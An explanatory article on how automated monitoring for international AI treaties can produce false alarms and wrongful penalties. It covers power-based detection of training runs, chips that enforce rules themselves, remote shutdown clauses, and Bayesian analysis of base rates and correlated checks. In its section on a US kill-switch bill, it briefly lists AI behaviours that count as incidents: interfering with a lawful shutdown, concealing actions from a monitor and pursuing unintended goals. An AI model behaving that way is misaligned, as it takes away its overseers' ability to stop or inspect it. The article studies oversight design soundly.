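# False Alarms and Erroneous Enforcement by Automated Treaty-Monitoring Systems

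## How a monitoring error becomes an enforcement error

Many international agreements include ways to check that the parties comply. Inspectors count missiles, seismometers record underground explosions, and cameras film stores of nuclear material. An automated treaty-monitoring system uses software for part of this work, comparing incoming readings with what a party has declared and raising an alarm when the two do not match. Any such system will sometimes raise a false alarm, also called a false positive, about a party that has done nothing wrong. The false alarm becomes erroneous enforcement if it leads to a penalty against that party, such as trade sanctions, a disabled data centre or, at worst, a military response.

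No AI system yet enforces a treaty, and the governments most concerned have only begun to talk. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made by AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Joint verification of limits on AI is still a research topic, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores what might be possible.

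The evidence on wrongful automated penalties under treaties is all indirect. Results from probability theory and game theory hold wherever their assumptions do, but they don't include the error rates of a real monitor. Nuclear accountants have long experience in choosing a false-alarm rate, though for a material they can weigh. Missile-warning records and old treaty accusations show how officials and governments handled doubtful alarms in the few cases that became public. Automated penalties in domestic government are the closest parallel, but they fall on individuals rather than states. Experiments test how people and AI systems judge alarms when the stakes are low. Treaty texts and legal practice show what governments were willing to sign and how much proof courts require. Much of this material is nuclear, and in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls the analogy with AI "methodological,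 not strategic", meaning that the ways of reasoning about uncertain evidence carry over, while the reasons states had for restraint may not.

### From a power reading to a penalty

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. The agreement covers training, the process that builds a model, but not inference, which is running the finished model for users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that large training runs serve as a proxy for dangerous systems because nobody understands the dangers of AI well enough to write a workable ban on the systems themselves. Suppose a data centre truthfully declares that it runs only inference, but the monitor reports a forbidden training run.

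*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only a power meter on the facility's supply, outside the operator's control. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing, which draws a lot of power, and pausing to exchange results, which draws less. This cycle repeats about once a second and appears as a narrow line in the power spectrum, a plot of how strongly the power swings at each frequency. The software splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how much each frequency stands out from its neighbours, or its contrast, in each frame. It then traces a slowly changing frequency across the frames, choosing the path with the highest total contrast. The score is the average contrast along that path.

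Every trace gets a score, including innocent ones. One simulated inference trace scored 0.73. The researchers set the threshold by simulating many innocent traces and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceeded, about 0.91. When a score is above the threshold, the software raises an alarm by declaring that the trace comes from training. At this stage, the alarm indicates only that the software detected a certain rhythm in a cable.

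The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons, has the best-developed vocabulary for the later steps. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes several stages. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between records and observations, and staff may resolve it if it can be "ascribed to innocent causes". An anomaly is more serious. It is an unusual condition that might result from diversion of material, or a problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Non-compliance is a violation of the state's obligations, and the agency's Statute sets out what its Board of Governors may do about it. In the data centre's case, the alarm becomes an anomaly when the reading does not fit the declaration and nobody has yet explained why. It becomes a finding of non-compliance only when an authorised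 body decides that the party broke the agreement.

Which body that is depends on the treaty. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that people who borrow from nuclear practice often mix two models, one in which the IAEA verifies what happens inside a state's civilian programme and the arms control model, in which the parties judge one another. In Daley's imagined agreement, a jointly governed technical secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. The two governments agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

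### Four outcomes and one threshold

Each test of the data centre can end in four ways.

| What the data centre is doing | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | Correct alarm | Missed violation (false negative) |
| Declared inference only | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence |

The false-alarm probability is the chance that a test of a compliant party raises an alarm, and the detection probability is the chance that a test of a violator does. Both depend on the same threshold, so they are hard to improve together. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real training, and lowering it does the reverse. This trade-off is worse the more the scores of compliant parties and violators overlap. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the scores hardly overlapped. At a 1% false-alarm probability, the monitor caught at least 96% of training runs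 whose operator made no attempt to hide them. However, all of these traces came from a model of a data centre, and traces from a real one may be messier.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training by reading chips' built-in counters, such as those for power, temperature and memory use. In measurements from real chips running ordinary workloads, it recognised about 99% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other workloads. Because it outputs a probability of training, users can change the cut-off for flagging without rebuilding the software. The paper suggests that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false positives, while a cloud company would want fewer, to avoid flagging paying customers.

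The measurements do not settle which of them is right. Daley gives the example of the 1963 test-ban talks, when seismology could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments, rather than seismological ones, about how much doubt a government could accept.

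Collecting more data or using a better instrument can reduce both errors at once by shrinking the overlap. The IAEA glossary recommends larger samples for this purpose. But more data averages out only random errors, and several causes of false alarms are not random.

### Where false alarms come from

An alarm can be false even when the meter and software both work correctly. The power in the innocent data centre's cable may really be swinging once a second for a reason unrelated to training. Kimpson and colleagues say their method detects a periodic schedule whatever produces it, so other computing jobs with a similar cycle will also set it off. The building's own hardware can too. Their example is a power-management controller, modelled on an oscillation in a real Nvidia A100 chip, that produces a persistent, slowly drifting line when no training is present.

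A fault in the monitoring equipment or its software is different because the signal was never in the building. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when they wipe surfaces with clean cotton to pick up traces of uranium or plutonium. A contaminated kit, another sample or the inspectors themselves can introduce material that gives a false result, so the IAEA has a procedure for swiping the team's hands and clothing before it enters a site. A power meter's error can be harder to notice. A meter that takes 20 readings a second without a filter in front of it would record a harmless 19 Hz ripple as a 1 Hz rhythm, which is in the band where the software looks for training. This is a systematic error, so repeating the measurement would give the same result every time.

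Correct data can also lead to a wrong conclusion. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their software on a single type of consumer chip and then applied it to data-centre chips, accuracy often fell below 50%, even though the readings were correct. Training it on eight types of chip brought accuracy on the ninth close to 100%, so this mistake is avoidable. A related error can occur when a verifier checks an operator's declared model by rerunning it and comparing the outputs, because harmless numerical noise makes an honest operator's outputs differ slightly from the verifier's. *DiFR* (2025) pools results from many honest set-ups and flags only outputs that fall outside their range, which works as long as the pool includes set-ups like the one under test. Whether the detected activity breaks the agreement is a separate legal question. The imagined agreement forbids only undeclared training above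 a certain size, so if the data centre spends an hour adjusting a small model, the monitor may correctly detect training but wrongly report a violation.

Finally, someone may try to frame an innocent party by running a program that copies the power schedule of training without training anything. Kimpson and colleagues reasonably leave such decoys out of their analysis, since an operator hiding a training run gains nothing by faking one. But a hostile government with an agent among the data centre's customters might benefit from a decoy. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring a single chip's power draw from outside, and prefers this to the chip's own readings because an operator can forge or replay those. Outside measurement doesn't protect against decoys,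 however, because their power swings are real.

Different causes of an alarm call for different evidence. A second meter will expose a broken one, but it will give the same reading as the first if the cause is an oscillating controller or a planted program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists cameras in data centres, suppliers' documents, checks of building designs and satellite or infrared images among the sources a monitor could use. These are mostly good for finding hidden chips or catching tampering, and would reveal little about what a declared chip was computing at a given time. The secretariat needs records of the jobs, or a visit, to establish that.

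### Where someone can stop it

A false alarm does no harm by itself, apart from the time it takes to investigate. Most go no further because someone stops them, as a Soviet duty officer did in 1983 when a satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The IAEA expects some false alarms and relies on its staff to investigate them. It keeps the false-alarm probability low, usually around 1%, to limit the number they must investigate.

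Rough arithmetic shows how much depends on those people. If the monitor tested each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day separately, at a 1% false-alarm probability, our innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. If an analyst passes on one in ten of them, the operator fails to explain one in ten of those, and the deciding body wrongly upholds one in ten of those that remain, then one false alarm in a thousand ends in a penalty. With these made-up fractions, the data centre would receive roughly one wrongful penalty a year, compared with about three a day if the alarm triggered the penalty directly.

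Designers would not run an automatic penalty at that setting. They would raise the threshold or judge longer stretches together (Kimpson and colleagues also work with a 0.1% false-alarm rate for a whole day's observation), accepting more missed violations if necessary. The arithmetic also overstates how much the human checks help. Three successive checks cut errors a thousandfold only if each adds new information. If the analyst, the secretariat and the deciding body all study the same power trace, and the controller's rhythm looks like training to all of them, the later checks will catch almost none of the errors.

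Automation does damage when it removes a chance for someone to stop an error. Software can take the reading, compute the score and raise the alarm without removing any such chance. The IAEA already describes a Near Real Time System that automatically checks a nuclear plant's declarations against data from safeguards equipment and, if everything agrees, notifies the operator that the next step may go ahead. That step is often irreversible, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. Because the system's automatic output is permission to proceed, a false mismatch should delay the plant while people find out what happened.

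An automated enforcer judges compliance and starts the penalty without a further human decision. Rahman and Tajdari briefly mention that one could classify every workload on the chips within a jurisdiction, then enforce the rules automatically through hardware limits on performance. They describe no human step between classification and enforcement. Proposals to disable chips remotely also raise the question of whether a person must decide before the penalty starts. For the data centre in the example, the operator's explanation would arrive after the machines had slowed down.

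The case for automatic shutdown, despite the risk of error, is that it is fast. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden run after the developers have finished and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. He proposes monitoring during training, a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, which could begin with closer inspection. This is slower than a switch in the hardware, but an unnecessary inspection is much easier to put right than an unnecessary shutdown.

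## Automated enforcement proposed for AI agreements, and what already exists

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements does not cover penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and does not specify the response. Shih and colleagues also concentrate on verification. They ask how to turn a policy goal into a claim that another government could check, and compare approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Other designs include stopping the chips, but they differ in whether a person has to make that decision first.

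### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

The British research agency ARIA commissioned a detailed design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case that holds an AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore count the operations used to train a model and report that the total stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model.

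The guarantee processor can also enforce the limit by blocking the chip. Enforcement is then automatic, and the only human decision comes earlier, when someone, possibly the chip's owner or a group of states, writes the rules. The case also contains sensors that detect attempts to open it. If they detect one, the device erases its secret keys and, in an optional version, also blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

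*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists "infrequent false positives" among 25 design goals and applies it to both the tamper sensors and the rule checks, but gives no target rate. It groups this goal with low cost and low power consumption, as ways to avoid burdening AI developers. Treating a false alarm as a disruption makes sense if the operator can restart the job afterwards, but much less sense if the alarm triggers the fuses, because no appeal can restore a destroyed chip.

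*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of treaty that could use this hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only supply evidence, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, most chips enforce common rules automatically. No state could rewrite these rules alone, so none could abandon them overnight. But this would require a program that recognises dangerous computing from technical data on the chip. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is fully possible, partly because the harm often depends on how people use the results.

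The designers of this enforcement hardware conclude that the verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the risks that motivated it. Their main worry about automatic rules is that one state might secretly learn to break the locks while its rivals' chips stayed locked. They therefore lean towards using the hardware to inform governments.

### Designs that leave the decision to people

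*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of them triggers a penalty. The paper urges caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An appendix covers how to act on ambiguous findings. A footnote adds that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would catch some cheats, but it would also wrongly implicate a compliant government that kept inspectors out to protect military secrets.

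The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Monitoring could involve inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and devices on the chips.

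One possible method is remote deactivation, which would let the treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, disable chips "if compliance cannot be verified". Under this wording, the council could act without a violation or an alarm. A related clause requires operators to power off hardware whenever the treaty's technical body judges that its methods cannot provide sufficient assurance, so a broken sensor might be enough to force a shutdown. That default is reasonable if unmonitored chips could lead to human extinction, as the drafters believe, but compliant operators would bear much of the burden.

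Under the draft's dispute procedure, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting, but the draft does not require them to wait. A government with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take protective actions, including cyber sabotage and military strikes. The draft describes these as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and diplomacy except in emergencies, and the council reviews them only afterwards. A false alarm could therefore lead to an attack before anyone had ruled on it. Inspections might not prevent this, because they need the council's consensus and either founding member could block a visit to its own territory.

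The draft's articles on monitoring chips, settling disputes and taking protective action do not discuss false positives. Neither does an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, though it describes the dispute process as a way to minimise unnecessary protective actions. The earlier version has no remote-deactivation clause, and a majority of its 15-member council can approve an inspection. However, it presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. If a monitor mistakenly measured an ordinary training run as above those limits, the operator would be accused of seeking superintelligence as well as of exceeding the limits.

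### Three ways to disable a chip

Each of these designs relies on one or more of three mechanisms, which behave differently when communication breaks down.

| Mechanism | What stops the chip | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remote command | An order from outside | The chip keeps running |
| Expiring licence | The lack of a valid renewal | The chip stops at the deadline |
| Built-in rule | A check on the device itself | The rule still applies |

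A remote command leaves time for a person to decide, but the chip cannot distinguish a justified order from a mistaken one, or from one sent by a thief with the right key. Scher and colleagues mention, as an optional addition, "mutual killswitches" that would let the United States or China permanently shut off the other's clusters if it left the treaty. A single wrong order could do irreversible damage. Petrie and colleagues guard against this by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Remote commands also fail against violators who disconnect their chips.

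A licence can restrict a chip even if the operator disconnects it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a signed digital file that permits a fixed amount of computing, measured, for example, in clock cycles or energy. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. If the unit is energy, an inefficient chip could use up its allowance before finishing the permitted work. Similarly, in the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could block any chip that has not installed a firmware update for about three months.

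This can penalise a compliant party without any alarm. The licensing office may be late, a network fault may block the file, or the clock on the chip may run fast. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and each renewal has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, about ten chips would stop every three months. But if all the renewals come from one server, a fault there could stop all 10,000 at once.

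Governments may also withhold renewals because of an unrelated dispute. Aarne and Petrie recognise that every device might lock if the states in charge could not agree on the next update. They suggest allowing some of those states to extend the current version, but it is hard to choose how many must sign. If one signature is enough, a state could secretly extend old, looser rules for its own chips. If most must sign, a small group could refuse in order to force concessions from the others. They also suggest a fallback that always permits small-scale computing, though they expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

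A rule built into the chip works without anyone sending an order or a renewal, but every chip with the same firmware will make the same mistake. If the rule wrongly classifies a common type of permitted job as forbidden, everyone running that type of job loses it, and nobody on site can override the decision. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the approving states must sign a new rule, while a smaller number can extend the old one, so keeping a faulty rule could be easier than correcting it. Aarne and Petrie also consider having rival blocs each supply a processor, with the device locking if the two disagree. This would protect against hidden backdoors, but a fault in either processor would stop a compliant chip.

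### How a compliant party could fail the checks

Location checks usually depend on timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the response times show roughly where it is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. It may be much closer, because a busy network or an indirect route also causes delay. An extra 5 milliseconds adds 500 kilometres to the maximum distance, which may be enough to extend the chip's possible location across a border.

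A nearby chip can therefore look distant, but a distant chip cannot look near unless someone has stolen its secret key. A slow answer means only that the chip has failed to prove where it is. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock that would disable any device that could not confirm it was close enough to an approved server. An outage at that server could then disable every chip that depended on it.

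Checks on what chips are doing can also go wrong by counting separate jobs as one. Suppose two customers of a cloud company each train a small model with 6 × 10²¹ operations. Neither needs approval under Scher and colleagues' draft. If the monitor combines the two jobs, they appear to be a single unreported run of 1.2 × 10²² operations.

Missing records can have the same effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a storage fault destroys 1% of the logs, 72,000 chip-hours go unexplained. At half their rated speed, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in that time, nearly 13 times the level at which the draft treaty requires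 approval.

Inventories are prone to simpler mistakes. Scher and colleagues would require an updated register every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and would count broken chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction. If a technician mistypes a serial number or throws away a dead circuit board, the records will show a missing chip, just as they would if it had been smuggled. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing operating licences to missing chips. This is one of the safer automatic penalties because it harms an honest owner only if the register is wrong and the chip is still in use.

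### Company rules, bills and a treaty proposal

By December 2026, Nvidia required location checks for cloud providers outside the United States. This is a company rule for its customers, and no treaty depends on it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that could be in place within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They note that the same methods could help monitor future international agreements. If governments reuse them, the same errors will carry over, possibly with much larger penalties.

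As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification before export. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had been tampered with. Officials would then decide what to do.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Ted Lieu dated July 2026, covers AI services rather than chips. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100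 million in damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

Deaths and financial losses are relatively easy to establish. Concealment is harder, because a gap in the logs might come from a model hiding its actions or from a logging fault. The emergency clause sets no standard of proof for deciding which, but it requires the order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must also preserve the model and its operating data, which would help it restart the service and challenge the order.

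A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a request that goes unanswered counts as denied. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company had a decision. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

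The only treaty proposal from a government is for biological weapons. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain in the speech what the system would measure, who would judge its results or what would follow from them. The convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate. Its members have strengthened it through non-binding measures agreed at review conferences, as Scher and colleagues note. It bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, so the same pathogen may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. An AI system that searched for suspicious purchases or experiments could easily flag a vaccine maker.

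### Speed or judgement

Automatic penalties are credible as well as fast. A government may hesitate to punish a powerful rival, and threats do little to deter a terrorist group that does not fear punishment. Petrie and colleagues argue that chips with built-in rules could work in both cases, because the chips prevent the forbidden computing instead of threatening a response later. The rules would also apply when a government would rather ignore an ally's violation.

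The value of this speed depends on how quickly a violation could do harm. Aarne and Petrie think automatic rules would be more stable if a brief breach could cause a catastrophe, or give one state a decisive advantage, before others could respond. With nearly continuous monitoring, the violator might have only hours, and in 2025 they did not find it particularly plausible that a breach could do either in that time. The case for automatic rules will become stronger if more capable AI makes this plausible.

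The case for having an official decide is that they can ask what a reading means, listen to the operator and answer for the result. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary would have to report each order to Congress and might have to defend it in court. When a built-in rule stops a chip, it is less clear whether the manufacturer, the programmers or the states that signed the firmware are responsible. But involving an official does not guarantee careful judgement. The bill sends the first appeal to the same Secretary who issued the order, and the Secretary can reject it by not acting on it.

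## Probability theory: why most alarms about rare violations are false

Whether an official or a chip decides on a penalty, the decision should depend on how likely the alarm is to be true. The false-alarm probability is instead the chance that a compliant party will trigger an alarm. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a bloodstain that would match 5% of unrelated people by coincidence. If there was a 1% chance before the test that a suspect was the source, a match raises that chance to about 17%, though a juror might conclude that it is 95%.

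### One thousand data centres

Bayes' rule converts one kind of probability into the other. It comes from calculating the same thing in two ways. The chance that a test both meets a violation and raises an alarm is the base rate times the detection probability. It is also the chance of any alarm times the chance that an alarm is true. Setting these equal and dividing by the chance of any alarm gives the rule. With V for a violation, C for compliance, A for an alarm, and P(V | A) for the probability of V given A:

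P(V | A) = P(V) × P(A | V) / [P(V) × P(A | V) + P(C) × P(A | C)]

In words, the chance that an alarm is true equals true alarms divided by all alarms, true and false.

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and the monitor tests each one weekly, making 52,000 tests a year, two of which coincide with a real violation. Each test has a 95% chance of detecting a violation if there is one and a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't. On average, the monitor raises 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms a year and 51,998 × 0.001, or about 52, false ones, so only about 3.5% of its alarms are true.

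This monitor gives the right answer in 99.9% of tests, but most of its alarms are false because it tests about 26,000 compliant cases for every violation. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) makes the same point about searches for extraterrestrial signals. In its example, the software errs 0.1% of the time, and a detection has about a 1% chance of being real.

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm probability would have to fall to about 1 in 27,000 with no loss of detection. Raising the alarm threshold helps, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that the extra missed violations can offset some of the gain. Better instruments may not reduce the workload if they also produce more data. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive rates in network monitoring fell about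 tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data grew by much more.

The average of 52 false alarms also doesn't show how they are distributed among data centres. If the errors are random, each compliant data centre has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If they have a lasting cause, such as an oscillating power controller, a single data centre could set off all 52 and look like a persistent violator.

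### What a second check adds

Now suppose that every alarm triggers a second check that has a 1% false-alarm probability and detects 95% of violations. The calculation for the second check can start from the result of the first, as *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) explains for successive radar readings. If the checks are independent, the second confirms about 1.8 of the 1.9 true alarms but only 0.52 of the 52 false ones. The share of true alarms rises to about 78%, but the two checks together catch only 90% of violations instead of 95%.

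Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, recommends using odds, which make it easier to see what each check contributes. The odds of a violation after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a violator produces that evidence than a compliant party does. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the first alarm and 0.95/0.01 = 95 for the second. If the odds start at 1 to 26,000, the first alarm raises them to about 1 to 27, and the second raises them to about 3.5 to 1.

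Multiplying the ratios in this way is valid only if the checks are independent. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, the paediatrician Roy Meadow treated the deaths as independent. He put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or surroundings can put both children in a family at risk, so one death makes another more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

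A treaty monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose a fifth of the first check's false alarms have a cause that always triggers a false alarm in the second check too, as a power controller's rhythm would with a second power meter. The second check would then confirm all 10.4 of those false alarms and 1% of the other 41.6.

| Checks | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
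| First check only | 1.9 | 52 | 3.5% |
| Two independent checks | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Two checks with a common cause | 1.8 | 10.8 | 14% |

The second check's likelihood ratio has fallen from 95 to less than 5. Adding a third check with the same weakness would leave the share of confirmed alarms that are true at about 14%, because the 10.4 shared errors would pass it too. For a confirmed alarm to be more likely true than false, the common cause must account for fewer than about one in 40 of the first check's false alarms. A new monitoring body would struggle to show this because it would need many alarms that it already knew were false.

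Using AI models from different companies as the two checks would not guarantee that their errors are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Taking a vote may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

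It may be possible to choose models that fail more independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much structure 38 models' answers had in common. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but their excess agreement was about half that of the most similar pairs. All these studies used exam questions or forecasts, so none gives the fraction of shared errors for a treaty monitor, though they do make zero a poor guess. A power meter and a site visit are more likely to fail separately than two models reading the same power trace.

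### How likely is likely enough

Even an exact probability does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability of a violation given all the evidence, F the cost of wrongly acting and M the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting is a mistake only if the party is compliant, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding back is a mistake only if there is a violation, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

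p > F / (F + M)

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. *The Uncertainty of Proof* (Ligertwood, 1976) works out two cases of Kaplan's formula. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

High stakes alone do not raise the threshold, because multiplying both costs by the same factor leaves it unchanged (Kaplow 2012, *Burden of Proof*). The threshold changes when the ratio of the costs changes, and that ratio is very different for an inquiry, a throttle (such as slowing the chips for a week) and a sanction. The units in this table are invented, and M is held constant for simplicity.

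| Measure | F | M | Act above | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 50 | 2% | One alarm (3.5%) |
| Throttle | 50 | 50 | 50% | Two independent checks (78%) |
| Sanction | 500 | 50 | 91% | More than either |

If the two checks share the common cause, the 14% probability of a violation justifies an inquiry but not a throttle. Using the sanction threshold for every response would leave alarms that deserve a few questions ignored, and using the inquiry threshold would punish parties that are almost certainly innocent. The table probably makes sanctions look too easy to justify, because a sanction prevents less further harm once a throttle has stopped the suspected run, which makes M smaller and the threshold higher.

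An inquiry also differs from the other two measures because it produces new evidence. Kaplow's 2013 article shows that the threshold for continuing an investigation should vary with how burdensome it would be to continue that case. An alarm with a 3.5% chance of being correct may be worth pursuing if one log file could settle it, while an alarm with a 10% chance may not be if it would require sending inspectors into a military site.

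If a threat moved so fast that wrongly holding back was 19 times as harmful as wrongly acting, the formula would set the threshold at a 5% probability of violation, which would justify shutting down data centres that were probably compliant. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) avoids this result by counting only retributive justice and undeserved punishment. Its threshold rises with the severity of the penalty (in one illustration, from 57% for theft to 91% for murder) and never falls below 50%. This is reasonable for a criminal court, but it leaves out deterrence and prevention, which are the main reasons to have an AI agreement. A better safeguard might be to reserve low thresholds for measures that are brief, reversible and compensated.

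### When the parties dispute the numbers

Rival governments are unlikely to agree on the base rate. If one believes that its rival is cheating in one test out of 50, it should put the probability of a violation at 95% after a single alarm. A government that accepts the 1-in-26,000 rate from the example should put it at 3.5% after the same alarm. Both governments have done the arithmetic correctly. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a model of an arms inspection that has this problem. The measuring device's error rates come from experiments, but the inspecting nation relies on its own beliefs about the likely methods of cheating, because data are sparse or missing.

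Past records might not resolve the dispute, because the base rate could be calculated for all data centres, for those in one country or for those run by its military, and each choice may give a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Günther proposes to avoid it by deriving the starting probability of guilt from the presumption of innocence, as one minus the threshold for conviction. With a 90% threshold, the starting probability is 10%, and the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 81 to convict. That would work badly here, because the first alarm's ratio of 950 is far above 81, yet more than 96% of such alarms are false in the example. A court can more plausibly start at 10% because investigators have usually singled out the defendant already, whereas the monitor tests everyone.

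Small disagreements about the starting probability matter less than Günther suggests. In his example, raising it from 12% to 13% raises the final probability from 84% to 91% and changes the verdict. But the example holds the overall probability of seeing the evidence fixed, so the evidence becomes stronger as the starting probability rises. If the evidence were as strong as in the 13% case, a starting probability of 12% would give a final probability of about 90%.

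Governments that start with very different estimates of the odds of a violation need stronger evidence to agree. To reach the sanction's 91% threshold after one alarm, a government must start with odds of at least 1 to 95. With two independent checks, odds of about 1 to 9,000 are enough, so a suspicious government and a fairly trusting one could reach the same conclusion. A monitor could help by reporting the likelihood ratio, which each government could apply to its own starting odds, instead of a single probability of guilt.

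The parties will also value the errors differently, because the accuser does not pay for the idle chips and the accused does not fear its own training run. If the accuser sets F at 50 and M at 500, its threshold is 9%. If the accused reverses the numbers, its threshold is 91%, and the two would disagree about whether to act on an alarm with a 14% chance of being true. Ligertwood warns that weighing consequences case by case can also make it too easy to punish people with little to lose. His example is an unemployed burglary suspect with a bad record, whom a jury could convict on slight evidence because a mistake would seem to do little harm. Under a treaty, a small state with few data centres might be in the same position. Fixing the thresholds before any accusation would reduce this risk, though powerful states would still have more influence over the numbers.

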